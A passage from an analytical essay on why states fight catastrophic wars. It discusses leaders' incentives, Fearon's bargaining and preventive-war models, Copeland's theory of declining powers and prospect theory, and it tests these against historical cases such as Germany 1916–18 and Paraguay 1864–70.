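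Evidence from civil wars mostly supports Goemans. Prorok studied wars between 1980 and 2010 and found that leaders made fewer concessions, and were less likely to end a war, when their supporters and opponents held them responsible for it. The evidence on democracies is less clear. Goemans expects them to leave losing wars quickly, but Nakao (2022) examines an argument that they are slow to accept bad terms because voters punish leaders who hastily break their prewar promises.

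Generals can also remove a leader, and they have a reason to if they could keep their lives and pensions under a settlement but the leader could not. A leader's gamble can therefore continue only while the people who could stop it expect to be punished too, or fear the leader more than the enemy.

### Germany from 1916 to 1918

Imperial Germany is Goemans's main example of a mixed regime. It had an elected parliament, but the Kaiser chose the chancellor, and in Prussia, by far the largest state, the rich had many times more voting power than workers. In August 1916, while the army was suffering enormous losses at Verdun and on the Somme, the Kaiser gave the Supreme Command to Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff.

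A government that cared only about the state's survival should have demanded less as its prospects worsened. But *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (Löffelbein 2017) describes how the Supreme Command and the nationalist War Aims Movement increased their demands as victory became less likely. These demands broke the wartime truce with the Social Democrats, who split in 1917. Goemans argues that Germany's rulers expected a peace without gains to lead to revolution, or at least to reforms that would end their rule, and that only large conquests could compensate the people for their suffering and preserve the old order.

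On 10 February 1918, Leon Trotsky tried to end the war in the east by declaring that Russia would stop fighting. Germany resumed its advance. The Bolsheviks announced on 21 February that they would accept its terms, and two days later they received harsher ones. This is consistent with German leaders acting out of fear for their position at home, but it doesn't add support for that explanation, because any winning state might do the same.

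The end of the war fits Goemans better. On 29 September 1918, Ludendorff told the Kaiser that the army needed an armistice. He also wanted ministers from the parliamentary parties to ask for it, so that they would take the blame. Within six weeks the Kaiser was in exile in the Netherlands, and Ludendorff soon fled to Sweden in disguise. Their fear of defeat had been reasonable. But Hindenburg kept his command and became president in 1925. According to the London Review of Books' *With Our Backs to the Wall*, he had effectively replaced the Kaiser as the figurehead of the war effort. It therefore isn't obvious whose fate an observer in 1917 should have tried to predict.

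There are two other explanations for why Germany fought on. 1914-1918-online's *Peace Initiatives* argues that until late 1918 both sides thought they had a reasonable chance of winning, so their leaders did not need a desperate gamble. This seems to explain the German offensive of spring 1918, which followed Russia's withdrawal, better than it explains the growing demands in late 1916. Isabel Hull's *Absolute Destruction* asks whether imperial Germany was coherent enough for war aims to guide how it fought. If it was not, the army's habits may have guided it instead. German officers had learned to answer every setback with more force, and nobody above them could make them stop.

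### When leaders start wars

The same reasoning applies to the start of a war. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans separate leaders who expect to lose office by regular means, such as an election, from those who expect to lose it by force, through a coup or a revolution. Leaders who expect a regular exit have much to lose from a war and little to gain. Those who expect to be forced out may already face prison or death, so a defeat can hardly make things worse for them, while a victory might save them. A war also lets a ruler send dangerous generals to a distant front.

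Chiozza and Goemans tested this on more than 80 years of international conflict and on Central American leaders between 1848 and 1918, and found that leaders who had reason to fear being removed by force were more likely to start conflicts. Nobody can observe a leader's fear, so they estimated it from things like past coups and the state of the economy, which may make war more likely in other ways too. Neighbours may see a chance to attack a country in turmoil, and its leader may strike first to protect the country.

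Before using the leader's interest to explain a particular war, an observer should check whether the leader was in danger before the crisis or only because of it. The explanation fits a ruler who faced mass protests the previous winter, but not one who was popular until the enemy's ultimatum arrived.

### Governments that disagree internally

A single leader's interest may not explain the decision. Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971) that people usually explain foreign policy as the choice of one rational actor, and he proposed two other models. In one, policy is the output of large organisations following their standard routines. In the other, governmental politics (often called bureaucratic politics), policy results from bargaining among officials who each see the problem from the position of their own office, and it may be a policy that none of them wanted.

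Germany's decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare fits the bargaining model well. In December 1916, the head of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, promised that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Hindenburg and Ludendorff supported the plan. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg opposed it because he expected it to bring the United States into the war, but he gave way in January 1917. The United States entered the war in April, and Britain did not make peace.

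Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison's approach understates presidents' responsibility, because a president appoints the senior officials and decides whom to listen to. The objection is stronger for some leaders than for others. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017) compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when the two presidents shared several advisers. George H. W. Bush had long experience of foreign policy and could check what his advisers told him. George W. Bush had little, and his advisers' biases had more effect on his decisions.

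Christopher Achen showed in a 1988 conference paper that a government whose officials argue bitterly can still act as if it were a single actor maximising a weighted average of their goals. Roughly, this happens if each official has consistent preferences, the government chooses what they all want whenever they agree, and each official's influence stays the same from one decision to the next. Achen's result is close to Harsanyi's about groups.

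Suppose that on a scale from -10 to +10, the chancellor rates submarine warfare at -6, the army rates it at +4 and the navy at +8. If the chancellor has 60% of the influence and the other two have 20% each, the weighted average is -1.2, and Germany holds back. If the army's share rises to 50% and the chancellor's falls to 30%, the average is +1.8, and Germany goes ahead. To an observer abroad, the state seems to have changed its mind, although all three ratings are the same as before.

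Wars often shift influence in this way, usually towards the armed forces, so Achen's conditions are most likely to fail when a forecaster most wants to rely on them. A forecaster who knows the officials' views can still use the weighted average, but must re-estimate the weights after every dismissal or defeat.

### Whether states reason well

In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states are usually rational. They call a state's policy rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and the main decision-makers reached it by open discussion. They reject the economists' definition because leaders in a crisis rarely know the probabilities needed to calculate expected utility. They also hold that a rational state puts survival above its other goals, and find that states almost always do.

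Mearsheimer and Rosato judge most of their historical cases rational, including Germany's decision for war in 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Their exceptions include the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which they think relied on bad theories and too little debate. By their standard, a rational policy can end in disaster, which is sensible because a well-reasoned decision can still fail through bad luck.

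Critics have replied that the standard is too easy to meet. Mearsheimer and Rosato decide which theories count as credible and accept a wide range, so most governments that discuss their plans will pass. In *Reasoning of State* (2019), Brian Rathbun had already argued that leaders vary considerably in how rationally they think, which would make rationality a poor assumption about states in general.

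Their argument also doesn't rule out the leader's interest as an explanation. A cabinet could discuss its options thoroughly, rely on an excellent theory of military power, and still choose the policy most likely to keep its own members alive. Germany's rulers may have done something like this in 1916. Rational discussion within a government is good evidence for claim (a), that the state has goals, but it does not show that those goals belong to anyone other than the people taking part in the discussion.

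### What citizens will accept

Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different versions of a story, suggest that the public is often no more cautious than whoever makes the decisions. Both explanations tend to rely on the public being more cautious.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) reports a 2015 survey that asked Americans to imagine a war that began when Iran sank an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. An invasion of Iran had stalled. The president could continue it and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad and kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb. About 48% preferred it in a version where two million Iranians would die.

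Other versions produced different results. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, 2020) found that people were less willing to support such an attack after being asked to think about the laws of war. In experiments by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare slides), people were less willing to attack a democracy than an autocracy, mostly because a democracy seemed less threatening and attacking it seemed less moral. The public's willingness to kill foreigners seems to depend quite strongly on how leaders and the media describe the choice.

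Accepting deaths among one's own people is a harder test. *At Any Cost* (2024), by Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon, reports a survey of 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, five months after the Russian invasion. Respondents compared pairs of strategies that differed in civilian and military deaths, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, and the results for Ukraine's territory and independence. They strongly preferred strategies that kept Ukraine independent and recovered all its territory, even when concessions would have meant fewer deaths or a smaller nuclear risk. The Ukrainian government was therefore doing what most Ukrainians wanted when it fought on in 2022, so its decision is almost no evidence for or against claim (b).

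Opinion can also change while the leader stays the same. In 2022, Gallup found that 73% of Ukrainians wanted to fight until victory. By July 2025, only 24% did, and 69% wanted to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. The polls miss people under occupation and soldiers at the front, but a change of this size is probably real. After that shift, observers could learn from comparing the government's actions with what the public wanted.

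### Signs that separate a state's goal from a leader's

**Whether policy changes when the leader does.** If a new leader who faces the same enemy and the same losses quickly accepts terms that the last one refused, the last leader was probably the reason for the refusal. The Korean armistice, for example, was signed within five months of Stalin's death. But a government may replace its leader because it has already decided to make peace. Deaths from illness or accident are better evidence, because they do not depend on how the war is going.

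Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used a similar idea in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), comparing assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that narrowly failed. Luck often decided whether the leader survived, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be alike. They found that a leader's death tended to make small conflicts worse, and they found some evidence that it shortened intense ones. The second result rests on few cases, but it suggests that large wars sometimes continue because of one person.

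An observer should also check whether the successor helped start the war. A successor who did may face the same punishment as the old leader and gamble for the same reasons, so the observer could learn little about the state from an unchanged policy.

A leader can more easily risk other people's lives when their own family and supporters stay safe. *No Kin in the Game*, by Eoin McGuirk, Nathaniel Hilger and Nicholas Miller, compared members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age, during the conscription wars of the twentieth century. Having a draft-age son made members 10% to 17% less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once the son was too old to be drafted. So even in a democracy, some of the apparent national resolve depended on legislators' own children not being at risk.

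Sharing a war's losses shows at most that a leader isn't simply leaving others to bear them, so this sign can mislead when used alone. Ludendorff lost two stepsons in the First World War and Bethmann Hollweg lost his eldest son, yet neither man's loss made Germany settle for a moderate defeat.

The changes a government makes as the danger grows are therefore the most useful evidence. If it drafts students in the provinces but not in the capital, keeps its best-equipped units near the palace, or moves its officials' families abroad, it is protecting the winning coalition. If it sends its loyal units to the front and keeps its leaders' families in a city under bombardment, self-interest explains its choices less well.

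## Calculating when a state would accept a catastrophic war

Goemans explains ruinous wars by what defeat does to leaders. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) considered such explanations very important but set them aside to ask when a state would fight if it were a single rational actor that bore the full losses from its wars. The organism view treats states roughly this way, so his answer shows what defenders of that view must assume to predict a catastrophic war.

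### Why a bargain usually exists

Both sides in a war would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement ends it, because they would have kept what the fighting destroyed. Fearon illustrates this with two states that dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each side at least $31.

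The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Suppose the whole stake is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A accepts any share above *p* − *a*, and B accepts any arrangement that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. The shares in between are the bargaining range, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7 in the dollar example. If A grew strong enough to win seven times in ten, the range would run from 0.5 to 0.9. A would get a better deal, but both states would still prefer a deal in that range to war.

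The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so the more destructive a war would be, the more settlements both sides prefer to it. This is a problem for claim (d), that a threatened state will accept catastrophic risk. A catastrophic war should be the easiest kind to avoid, and anyone who predicts one has to explain why bargaining would fail.

Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of what is at stake. The costs of a skirmish over a worthless island are therefore high even if few people die, while those of a war for independence may be low even if it kills a tenth of the population. He also assumes that leaders do not enjoy taking risks. A leader who did would resemble a compulsive gambler, accepting one bet after another until the state and the regime were gone. Fearon suggests Hitler as a possible example.

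### How bargaining can fail

One reason is private information. If both states in the dollar example are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Rational leaders could in principle correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

Fearon's main example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. In 1903 the Tsar refused a series of Japanese proposals about Korea and Manchuria, partly because he and his advisers believed Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese knew more about Russia's forces in the region than Russia knew about theirs. Announcing this would not have worked, because the Russians would have dismissed it as a bluff, and explaining their plan of attack would have spoiled the plan.

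Private information could also explain why a small state would fight a war it expects to lose. The state may want others to learn how hard it is to subdue, and Fearon mentions Finland and the Chechens as possible cases. Such a state would appear to be sacrificing its people for its own sake, when it might be protecting them from the next attack.

Fearon doubts that private information about military strength is often decisive. He knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because an enemy stood firm, as rational leaders should. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that ignorance is a poor explanation for long wars, because each side knows the other well after a few years of fighting. It also does not explain why Britain became more willing to fight as Hitler's aims became clearer in 1939.

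States may also go to war because they cannot divide something they both want. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts this reasoning but thinks states can nearly always even out a bargain with money or other concessions.

Powell goes further and denies that indivisible stakes explain war at all. Suppose A would win a war over one city with probability 0.6, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the city's value. War is then worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both should prefer it, but the loser of the draw would not hand over the city. On Powell's argument, the obstacle to settling a dispute over national independence is also that nobody can enforce the result, even though independence seems perfectly indivisible.

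That obstacle is a commitment problem, and Fearon describes several kinds. When striking first gives a large advantage, each side has a reason to break any agreement by attacking. If striking first would give either state an 80% chance of victory, peace could hold only if a war would cause them combined losses of more than 0.6. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages this large are rare, and that smaller ones mainly narrow the range of workable bargains. The commitment problem that matters most for declining states is the one that leads to preventive war.

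### A preventive war in two periods

Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute something, such as the revenue from a strait, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war keeps the stake for the current period and any later one. The declining state would win with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second, and a war would cost it *c*.

If it attacks now, it has a 0.8 chance of two stakes, so attacking is worth 1.6 − *c*.

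If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole stake, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period the rising state is stronger and offers only enough to prevent a war, which is what the declining state could expect from fighting then. That is 0.3 − *c*, or nothing if *c* is more than 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 plus the larger of 0.3 − *c* and 0.

When *c* is below 0.3, attacking is better than waiting by 0.3. When *c* is higher, waiting is worth 1 and attacking is worth 1.6 − *c*. The declining state therefore attacks whenever its loss from the war would be less than 0.6.

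In every case, there is a bargain that both sides prefer to war. If *c* is 0.5, attacking is worth 1.1 to the declining state, while a promise of 0.7 in each period would be worth 1.4 if kept. The rising state would get 0.6 in total, compared with at most 0.4 from a war. But once the rising state is stronger, it can take the entire second stake without provoking an attack, and the declining state knows this in advance.

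Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods but works the same way. He stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or motives.

Powell shows that several other causes of war have the same structure, and that whether they lead to war depends on how large and sudden the shift in power is. If the declining state's chance of victory fell only from 0.8 to 0.6, attacking would never be better than waiting, however little damage the war did. He also considers shifts in power between factions within a country that cannot make binding promises to each other. These shifts may lead the country to war even if it would have stayed at peace as a single agent.

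A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. Without such a transfer, rivals have little reason to trust a rising state's promises. Before 1914, Russia could have promised Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once its army had grown. Fearon thinks German fears of this growth made Berlin more willing to risk war in July 1914 but did not cause the war by themselves.

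### What the organism claim says about the cost

The number *c* depends on whose losses count, and the claim that states act like organisms is essentially a claim about *c*. Suppose the war in the example would kill 30% of the declining state's people, the whole population is worth 3 on the same scale as the stakes, and other damage comes to 0.1. A government that counts its citizens fully puts *c* at 1.0 (30% of 3, plus 0.1) and does not attack. A state that treats its citizens as a body treats replaceable cells might count them at a fifth of their worth, which lowers *c* to 0.28 and leads it to attack.

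Suppose that a leader gives full weight to citizens' welfare but would personally lose 0.6 by conceding the second stake or by losing the war. Attacking is worth 0.6 to the country, and the leader subtracts 0.12 for the 20% chance of defeat, which leaves 0.48. Waiting is worth 1 to the country, and the leader subtracts 0.6 for conceding the second stake, which leaves 0.4. This leader also attacks, for a reason close to gambling for resurrection.

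| Who decides | *c* | Attack now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts citizens fully | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Waits |
| Counts citizens at a fifth | 0.28 | 1.32 | 1.02 | Attacks |
| Counts citizens fully but loses 0.6 personally by conceding or by defeat | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.4 | Attacks |
| Counts citizens fully but expects 10% to die | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Attacks |
| Counts citizens fully but values each stake at 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Attacks |

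In the last two rows, one government attacks because it underestimates casualties, and the other because it cares more about what is at stake. The second government's citizens may agree with it, as most Ukrainians did in 2022. Neither motive has anything to do with organisms or frightened rulers. An observer who sees only the attack can't tell the four attackers apart.

If the expected death toll rose from 30% to 35%, the leader with a personal stake would give up the attack. The state that counts citizens at a fifth would still attack unless more than about 83% of them were likely to die. An offer of safe retirement would also stop the leader but not the state. However, a ruler who wanted the strait and cared nothing for the citizens would respond to both changes as the organism-like state would, so these calculations cannot replace evidence about who is protecting whom.

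A little contempt for its citizens is also enough to make the state in this example attack. It attacks if it values them at less than about 56% of their full worth. Many governments that nobody would compare to a beehive may value their citizens less than that when the dead are mostly poor, rural or from a minority.

Planning further ahead has a similar effect. Suppose the stake returns every year for ever, power shifts after one year as before, and each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before it. The stakes are then worth 10 in total, and in Fearon's model the declining state attacks if it expects to lose less than 7 by fighting. It therefore accepts losses of up to 70% of the total at stake, compared with 30% in the two-period version. A state that planned for centuries would accept much worse wars than a president who thinks about the next election. This is perhaps the most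 plausible reason the organism view could give for expecting catastrophic war, since Levin defines agents by how far ahead their goals reach. But citizens with grandchildren may look further ahead than their government.

### Declining powers

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the state most likely to start a major war is a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. Where there are several great powers, it has to be much stronger than any of the others, because it may end up fighting more than one. Where there are only two, it may attack a rival of about equal strength, as in the wars between Sparta and Athens and between Carthage and Rome.

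adambrown.info's *Copeland*, a set of study notes on the book, lists what such a state considers. It looks at how strong it is now, how far it will fall if it does nothing drastic, and how likely that fall is. It also asks whether hard-line policies would stop the decline, how likely they are to cause a war by accident, and whether the rising state would attack later. According to the notes, Copeland assumes that it then picks the option with the highest expected probability of survival.

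A state might have an 80% chance of surviving a war now and a 30% chance of surviving one later. If it thinks decline is 80% likely, and that a stronger rival would then attack half the time, waiting gives it a 72% chance of survival, less than war now offers, so it attacks. If it thinks decline is only 40% likely, waiting gives it an 86% chance and it stays at peace. A blockade that was sure to halt the rival's growth, but carried a 10% risk of starting a war now, would give it a 98% chance. Copeland's state therefore has good reason to try dangerous pressure before war. Thomas Schelling analysed this sort of shared risk in nuclear crises.

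This calculation leaves out the number of dead. A state that followed the rule strictly would make the same choice whether the war killed 3% of its people or 60%, as long as the state itself survived. This is the purest form of the claim that states act like organisms, but Copeland assumes it, and the wars he explains do not show that it is true. Germany's leaders in 1914 could have feared Russian growth and still had a limit on how many German deaths they would accept, especially as many people expected a short war.

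According to the publisher's description on Labyrinth Books' page for *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland finds causes of both World Wars and the Cold War that transcend personalities and styles of government. If he is right, a leader's fear of punishment does little to explain the largest wars. But a test of the theory should also include powers that declined and did not fight. Britain was losing ground to the United States around 1900, and in 1901 it gave up its treaty right to a share in any canal across Central America. Copeland could fairly reply that Britain had little reason to expect an American attack, but then the forecast depends on a judgement about the rival's intentions as much as on the balance of power.

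### Possible and probable threats

Brooks argues in *Dueling Realisms* (1997) that realists disagree, mostly without noticing, about how states judge the risk of war. Neorealists such as Waltz treat states as planning for any possible conflict. Other realists, whom Brooks calls postclassical, think states respond to how probable a conflict is. In their view, a government may rationally leave itself a little exposed if an attack is unlikely and the money would do more good in the economy.

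Neorealists give three justifications for worst-case planning. War can mean mass murder or the destruction of the state, nobody can be sure of another state's present or future intentions, and a state has no protection except what it provides for itself. Brooks replies that a rational state could accept all three points and still weigh probabilities. He also argues that the worst-case assumption explains most of what neorealists attribute to anarchy, and that it amounts to a psychological assumption that the people involved are highly fearful.

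The distinction matters a great deal in the two-period example. Suppose the state that counts its citizens at a fifth faces some chance that its rival will grow and press its advantage, and otherwise keeps the second stake as well. Attacking is still worth 1.32. If the chance is 5%, waiting is worth about 1.95, so attacking would be foolish. The state attacks only if it thinks the chance is above roughly 70%, whereas a state that treated the possibility as a certainty would attack even at 5%. So placing a low value on citizens isn't enough to cause a war, and it may matter less than exaggerated fear.

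Worst-case planning need not lead to an attack either. The worst result of attacking is a lost war, which gives this state −0.28. The worst result of waiting and then conceding is 1.02. A government that judged both options by their worst results would therefore wait. Most neorealists use the worst-case assumption to explain why states arm themselves and look for allies, and they would need a further argument to show that it leads to preventive war.

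Brooks cites North Korea as a state that has put its army far ahead of its economy, and Britain in the mid-1930s and Ukraine after independence as states that did the reverse. Ukraine's low estimate of the danger in the 1990s may have been reasonable, even though Russia invaded two decades later. Worst-case planners will take the invasion as proof that they are right, but a single invasion is little evidence either way.

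### Why losses weigh more than gains

Fearon, Copeland and Brooks all assume that decision-makers calculate consistently, but experiments suggest that individuals don't. *Prospect Theory in International Relations*, an article in a student journal, reports an experiment in which 80% of people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a sure loss of $3,000. In both cases, most people chose the option that was worse on average.

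Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, assumes that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Levy notes in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997) that people typically want about twice as much money to give something up as they would pay to get it. They also adjust to gains almost at once but to losses slowly.

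Levy predicts from this that leaders will take more risks to keep territory, reputation or support at home than to gain more of them, and that after a setback they will take excessive risks to recover. If an army captures a province, its government may soon regard the province as its own, while the other side still counts it as stolen. Both would then be taking risks to avoid a loss, which could help explain why bargaining over occupied land is so hard.

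Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities allow a rough test on the two-period example. With a war cost of 0.5, changing only the state's reference point changes its decision. A state that regards both stakes as its own sees conceding the second as a sure loss and attacks, while one that already counts both as lost sees the first as a sure gain and waits.

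For a state that regards both stakes as its own, however, risk-taking over losses by itself only raises the highest cost at which the state attacks from 0.6 to about 0.63. People also give too much weight to small probabilities, such as the 20% chance of defeat here, and including that tendency lowers the limit to about 0.52. The gamble in the experiment was attractive because people had a chance of losing nothing, and there is no such chance in a war that is expected to kill a large part of the population.

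Levy sees other obstacles. The pattern of risk-taking over losses may not hold when the losses are catastrophic, which is the case that matters for claim (d). Prospect theory also does not explain how people choose a reference point, so an analyst can usually find one that fits what a government did. Finally, the theory describes individuals and does not explain how a cabinet or ministry decides together.

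Recent work has weakened this last objection. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments in which people made foreign policy choices in groups. The groups were as prone as individuals to take risks to avoid losses, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. Diverse groups behaved much like similar-minded ones. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, studied how teams of different sizes, with different voting rules, played a bluffing game that resembles an international crisis. The teams' behaviour departed from the standard prediction for perfectly rational players.

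These participants did not run countries, and none of their decisions put a city at risk. Even if cabinets behave as the groups did, the result does little to support the idea that a state has a mind of its own, because the groups mostly reproduced their members' biases. The result does make it more reasonable to forecast a government's behaviour from what psychologists know about people.

### What the models leave open

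The analyst chose every number in the two-period example. Nobody has measured a population as worth three times the revenue of a strait, and a different figure could reverse the result. At 1.5 times, a government that counted its citizens fully would put *c* at 0.55 and attack. Governments don't publish such valuations, so analysts tend to infer them from past wars. Explaining those wars by the same valuations is then circular. A forecast needs a value estimated from something else, such as how much a government spends on shelters or which towns it evacuated in an earlier crisis.

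The result also depends on who sets the terms. In the example, the rising state takes everything it can in the second period, whereas in Powell's version the declining state makes the offers. If a war would also do 0.28 of damage to the rising state, then under Powell's version the rising state would accept 0.42 of the second stake and leave 0.58. Waiting would be worth up to 1.58 to the declining state, and even the state that counts its citizens at a fifth would keep the peace. Real negotiations fall somewhere in between, and exactly where may depend on the diplomats' skill.

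Even with the right numbers, such models have a limited ability to predict any one conflict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, a forecaster can reasonably say that a group of declining states is at higher risk of war than others, but should be much less confident about which of them will fight.

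The calculation in the example is least reliable for the largest losses, because it treats every death as an equal loss to the state. A state that valued its citizens at less than a sixth of their worth would therefore go to war even if everyone was certain to die. That is absurd, because a state cannot survive without people, just as a body cannot survive without cells. The loss from each further death must rise steeply at some point before everyone is dead, as the state runs out of people to staff hospitals, power stations and the army, but nobody knows where that point is. By some estimates, Paraguay lost more than half its people in the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–70) and still survived as a state, but historians dispute the figures, and a farming country of the 1860s is a poor guide to one that depends on power stations.

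Some people would consider the death of a whole people infinitely bad. Every option that might cause it is then infinitely bad too, so expected values can't rank those options. A government can still choose the option that makes annihilation least likely. This is Copeland's rule applied to the survival of the people instead of the state, and it can lead to the opposite choice. A government that expected an occupier to spare the population would surrender its independence rather than risk a nuclear war, while one that expected extermination would fight.

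## Checking the claim against wars in which states faced destruction

Many governments have had to choose between surrender and a ruinous war, so both sides of the argument can find examples. Someone who thinks states fight to the death can cite Paraguay, whose war of 1864–70 lasted until Brazilian soldiers killed its president. A sceptic can cite Denmark, whose government surrendered about two hours after the German invasion began in April 1940.

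### Choosing the cases

The usual lists of wars leave out states that yield at once, because they normally include a conflict between states only if at least 1,000 people died in the fighting. Denmark, which lost about 16 soldiers when Germany invaded in April 1940, is missing, and so is Czechoslovakia, which Germany occupied in March 1939 almost without fighting. A researcher who used only such a list would conclude that threatened states nearly always fight. Fazal's list of dead states instead leaves out states that gave something up and survived, as Finland did in 1944.

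In a fairer test, a researcher would first collect every case in which a state seemed likely to lose its independence or its regime, whether or not a war followed, and then record what the state did, who decided and who suffered. The table applies this method to a few cases. Most come from the Second World War, so although they can refute a claim about what states always do, they cannot show how often states behave that way.

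| State | What it did | Who decided | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, 1864–70 | Fought until its ruler died | President López | Most of the population |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938–39 | Yielded twice | Presidents Beneš and Hácha | People under occupation, above all Jews |
| Poland, 1939 | Fought, and its government went into exile | The government, with wide public support | About one citizen in six died |
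| Denmark, 1940 | Yielded within hours | The king and cabinet | Few people at first |
| France, 1940 | Signed an armistice after six weeks | Marshal Pétain's new cabinet | Prisoners of war, forced labourers and Jews |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 1940 | Yielded to Soviet ultimatums | Their presidents and ministers | People whom the Soviet Union deported or shot |
| Finland, 1944 | Gave up territory | President Mannerheim and parliament | Soldiers and people from the lost areas |
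| Germany, 1944–45 | Fought until conquered | Hitler | Soldiers, civilians and the regime's prisoners |
| Japan, 1945 | Surrendered | The emperor, after a tied council | Soldiers and people in the bombed cities |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Dissolved | Leaders of its republics | Few died at the time, but many became poor |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Fought and negotiated | An elected government | Soldiers and civilians near the front |
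| Iran, 2025–26 | Fought and negotiated | A small circle around the supreme leader | Civilians and members of the security forces |

Both groups, the states that fought and the states that yielded, include democracies and dictatorships, so the type of government does not separate them.

### Which wars become unlimited

Most wars end long before either state is in danger. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) studied 103 wars between states since the Napoleonic period and found that half ended within about four months. The 10% that were both long (over a year) and intense (with deaths mounting quickly) accounted for 86% of all battle deaths.

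Weisiger attributes the difference to the reasons for fighting. In a war of optimism, the two sides disagree about who would win. Battles correct the mistake, and heavy fighting corrects it faster. Saddam Hussein, for example, dropped most of his demands within weeks in 1991, once he saw how badly he had underestimated the coalition against him. Wars that leaders start for their own purposes are also limited, because the public, the army or colleagues eventually stop them. Fighting is less likely to resolve a commitment problem. A ruler who attacked for fear of decline still faces that decline after losing a battle, and so has reason to keep fighting until one side wins a very large victory.

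Nobody can measure fear of decline directly, so Weisiger substituted the change in the two sides' relative power over the ten years before a war, because leaders tend to expect a trend to continue or a rival's temporary weakness to pass. The table compares his estimates for wars that followed a small change with those for wars that followed a large one, holding other conditions at typical values.

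| | After a small change in power | After a large change in power |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | Under two months | About six months |
| Share lasting over a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Share killing over 100,000 soldiers | Well under 1% | About 10% |
| Share ending in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |

The substitute misses British fears of Russia before the Crimean War, and it gives a high score to the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, where there is no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The pattern also passes the usual statistical tests only when the analysis accounts for other influences, such as terrain. But it appears in deaths, duration and spending, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one measure.

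Weisiger also tested Goemans's argument that mixed regimes are especially reluctant to end losing wars, and found that they behaved much like dictatorships. This weakens the argument as a general rule, although it may still be right about Germany in 1916–18.

The theory's account of how the enemy responds is its most useful part for judging claim (d), that a state will accept catastrophic risk to preserve itself. When a state attacks because it fears something its target never meant to do, the target tends to conclude that the attacker is aggressive by nature and would break any treaty, so it demands unconditional surrender. The attacker, now in danger, may want to negotiate but have nobody to negotiate with. An observer looking only at the death toll would think the attacker was sacrificing its people to avoid yielding, when it may have no tolerable terms to accept.

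### Paraguay, 1864–70

Paraguay lay between Brazil and Argentina, and its trade reached the sea by rivers that its neighbours could close. Both disputed its borders. Paraguay had survived by playing them off against each other, but in the early 1860s Argentina's leader, Bartolomé Mitre, moved closer to Brazil. In 1864 Brazil sent troops into Uruguay to help rebels overthrow a government friendly to Paraguay. Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, reportedly told a European adviser that if war with Brazil did not come now, it would come at a less convenient time.

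López attacked Brazil at the end of 1864 and Argentina a few months later. Weisiger finds reasons for these attacks, which historians have called insane. Paraguay had the largest and best-equipped army in the region. Justo José de Urquiza, a powerful Argentine governor and a rival of Mitre, had reportedly offered to side with Paraguay if it fought Brazil, but he stayed loyal to Mitre. By September 1865, Paraguay had lost a decisive naval battle and its forward army had surrendered.

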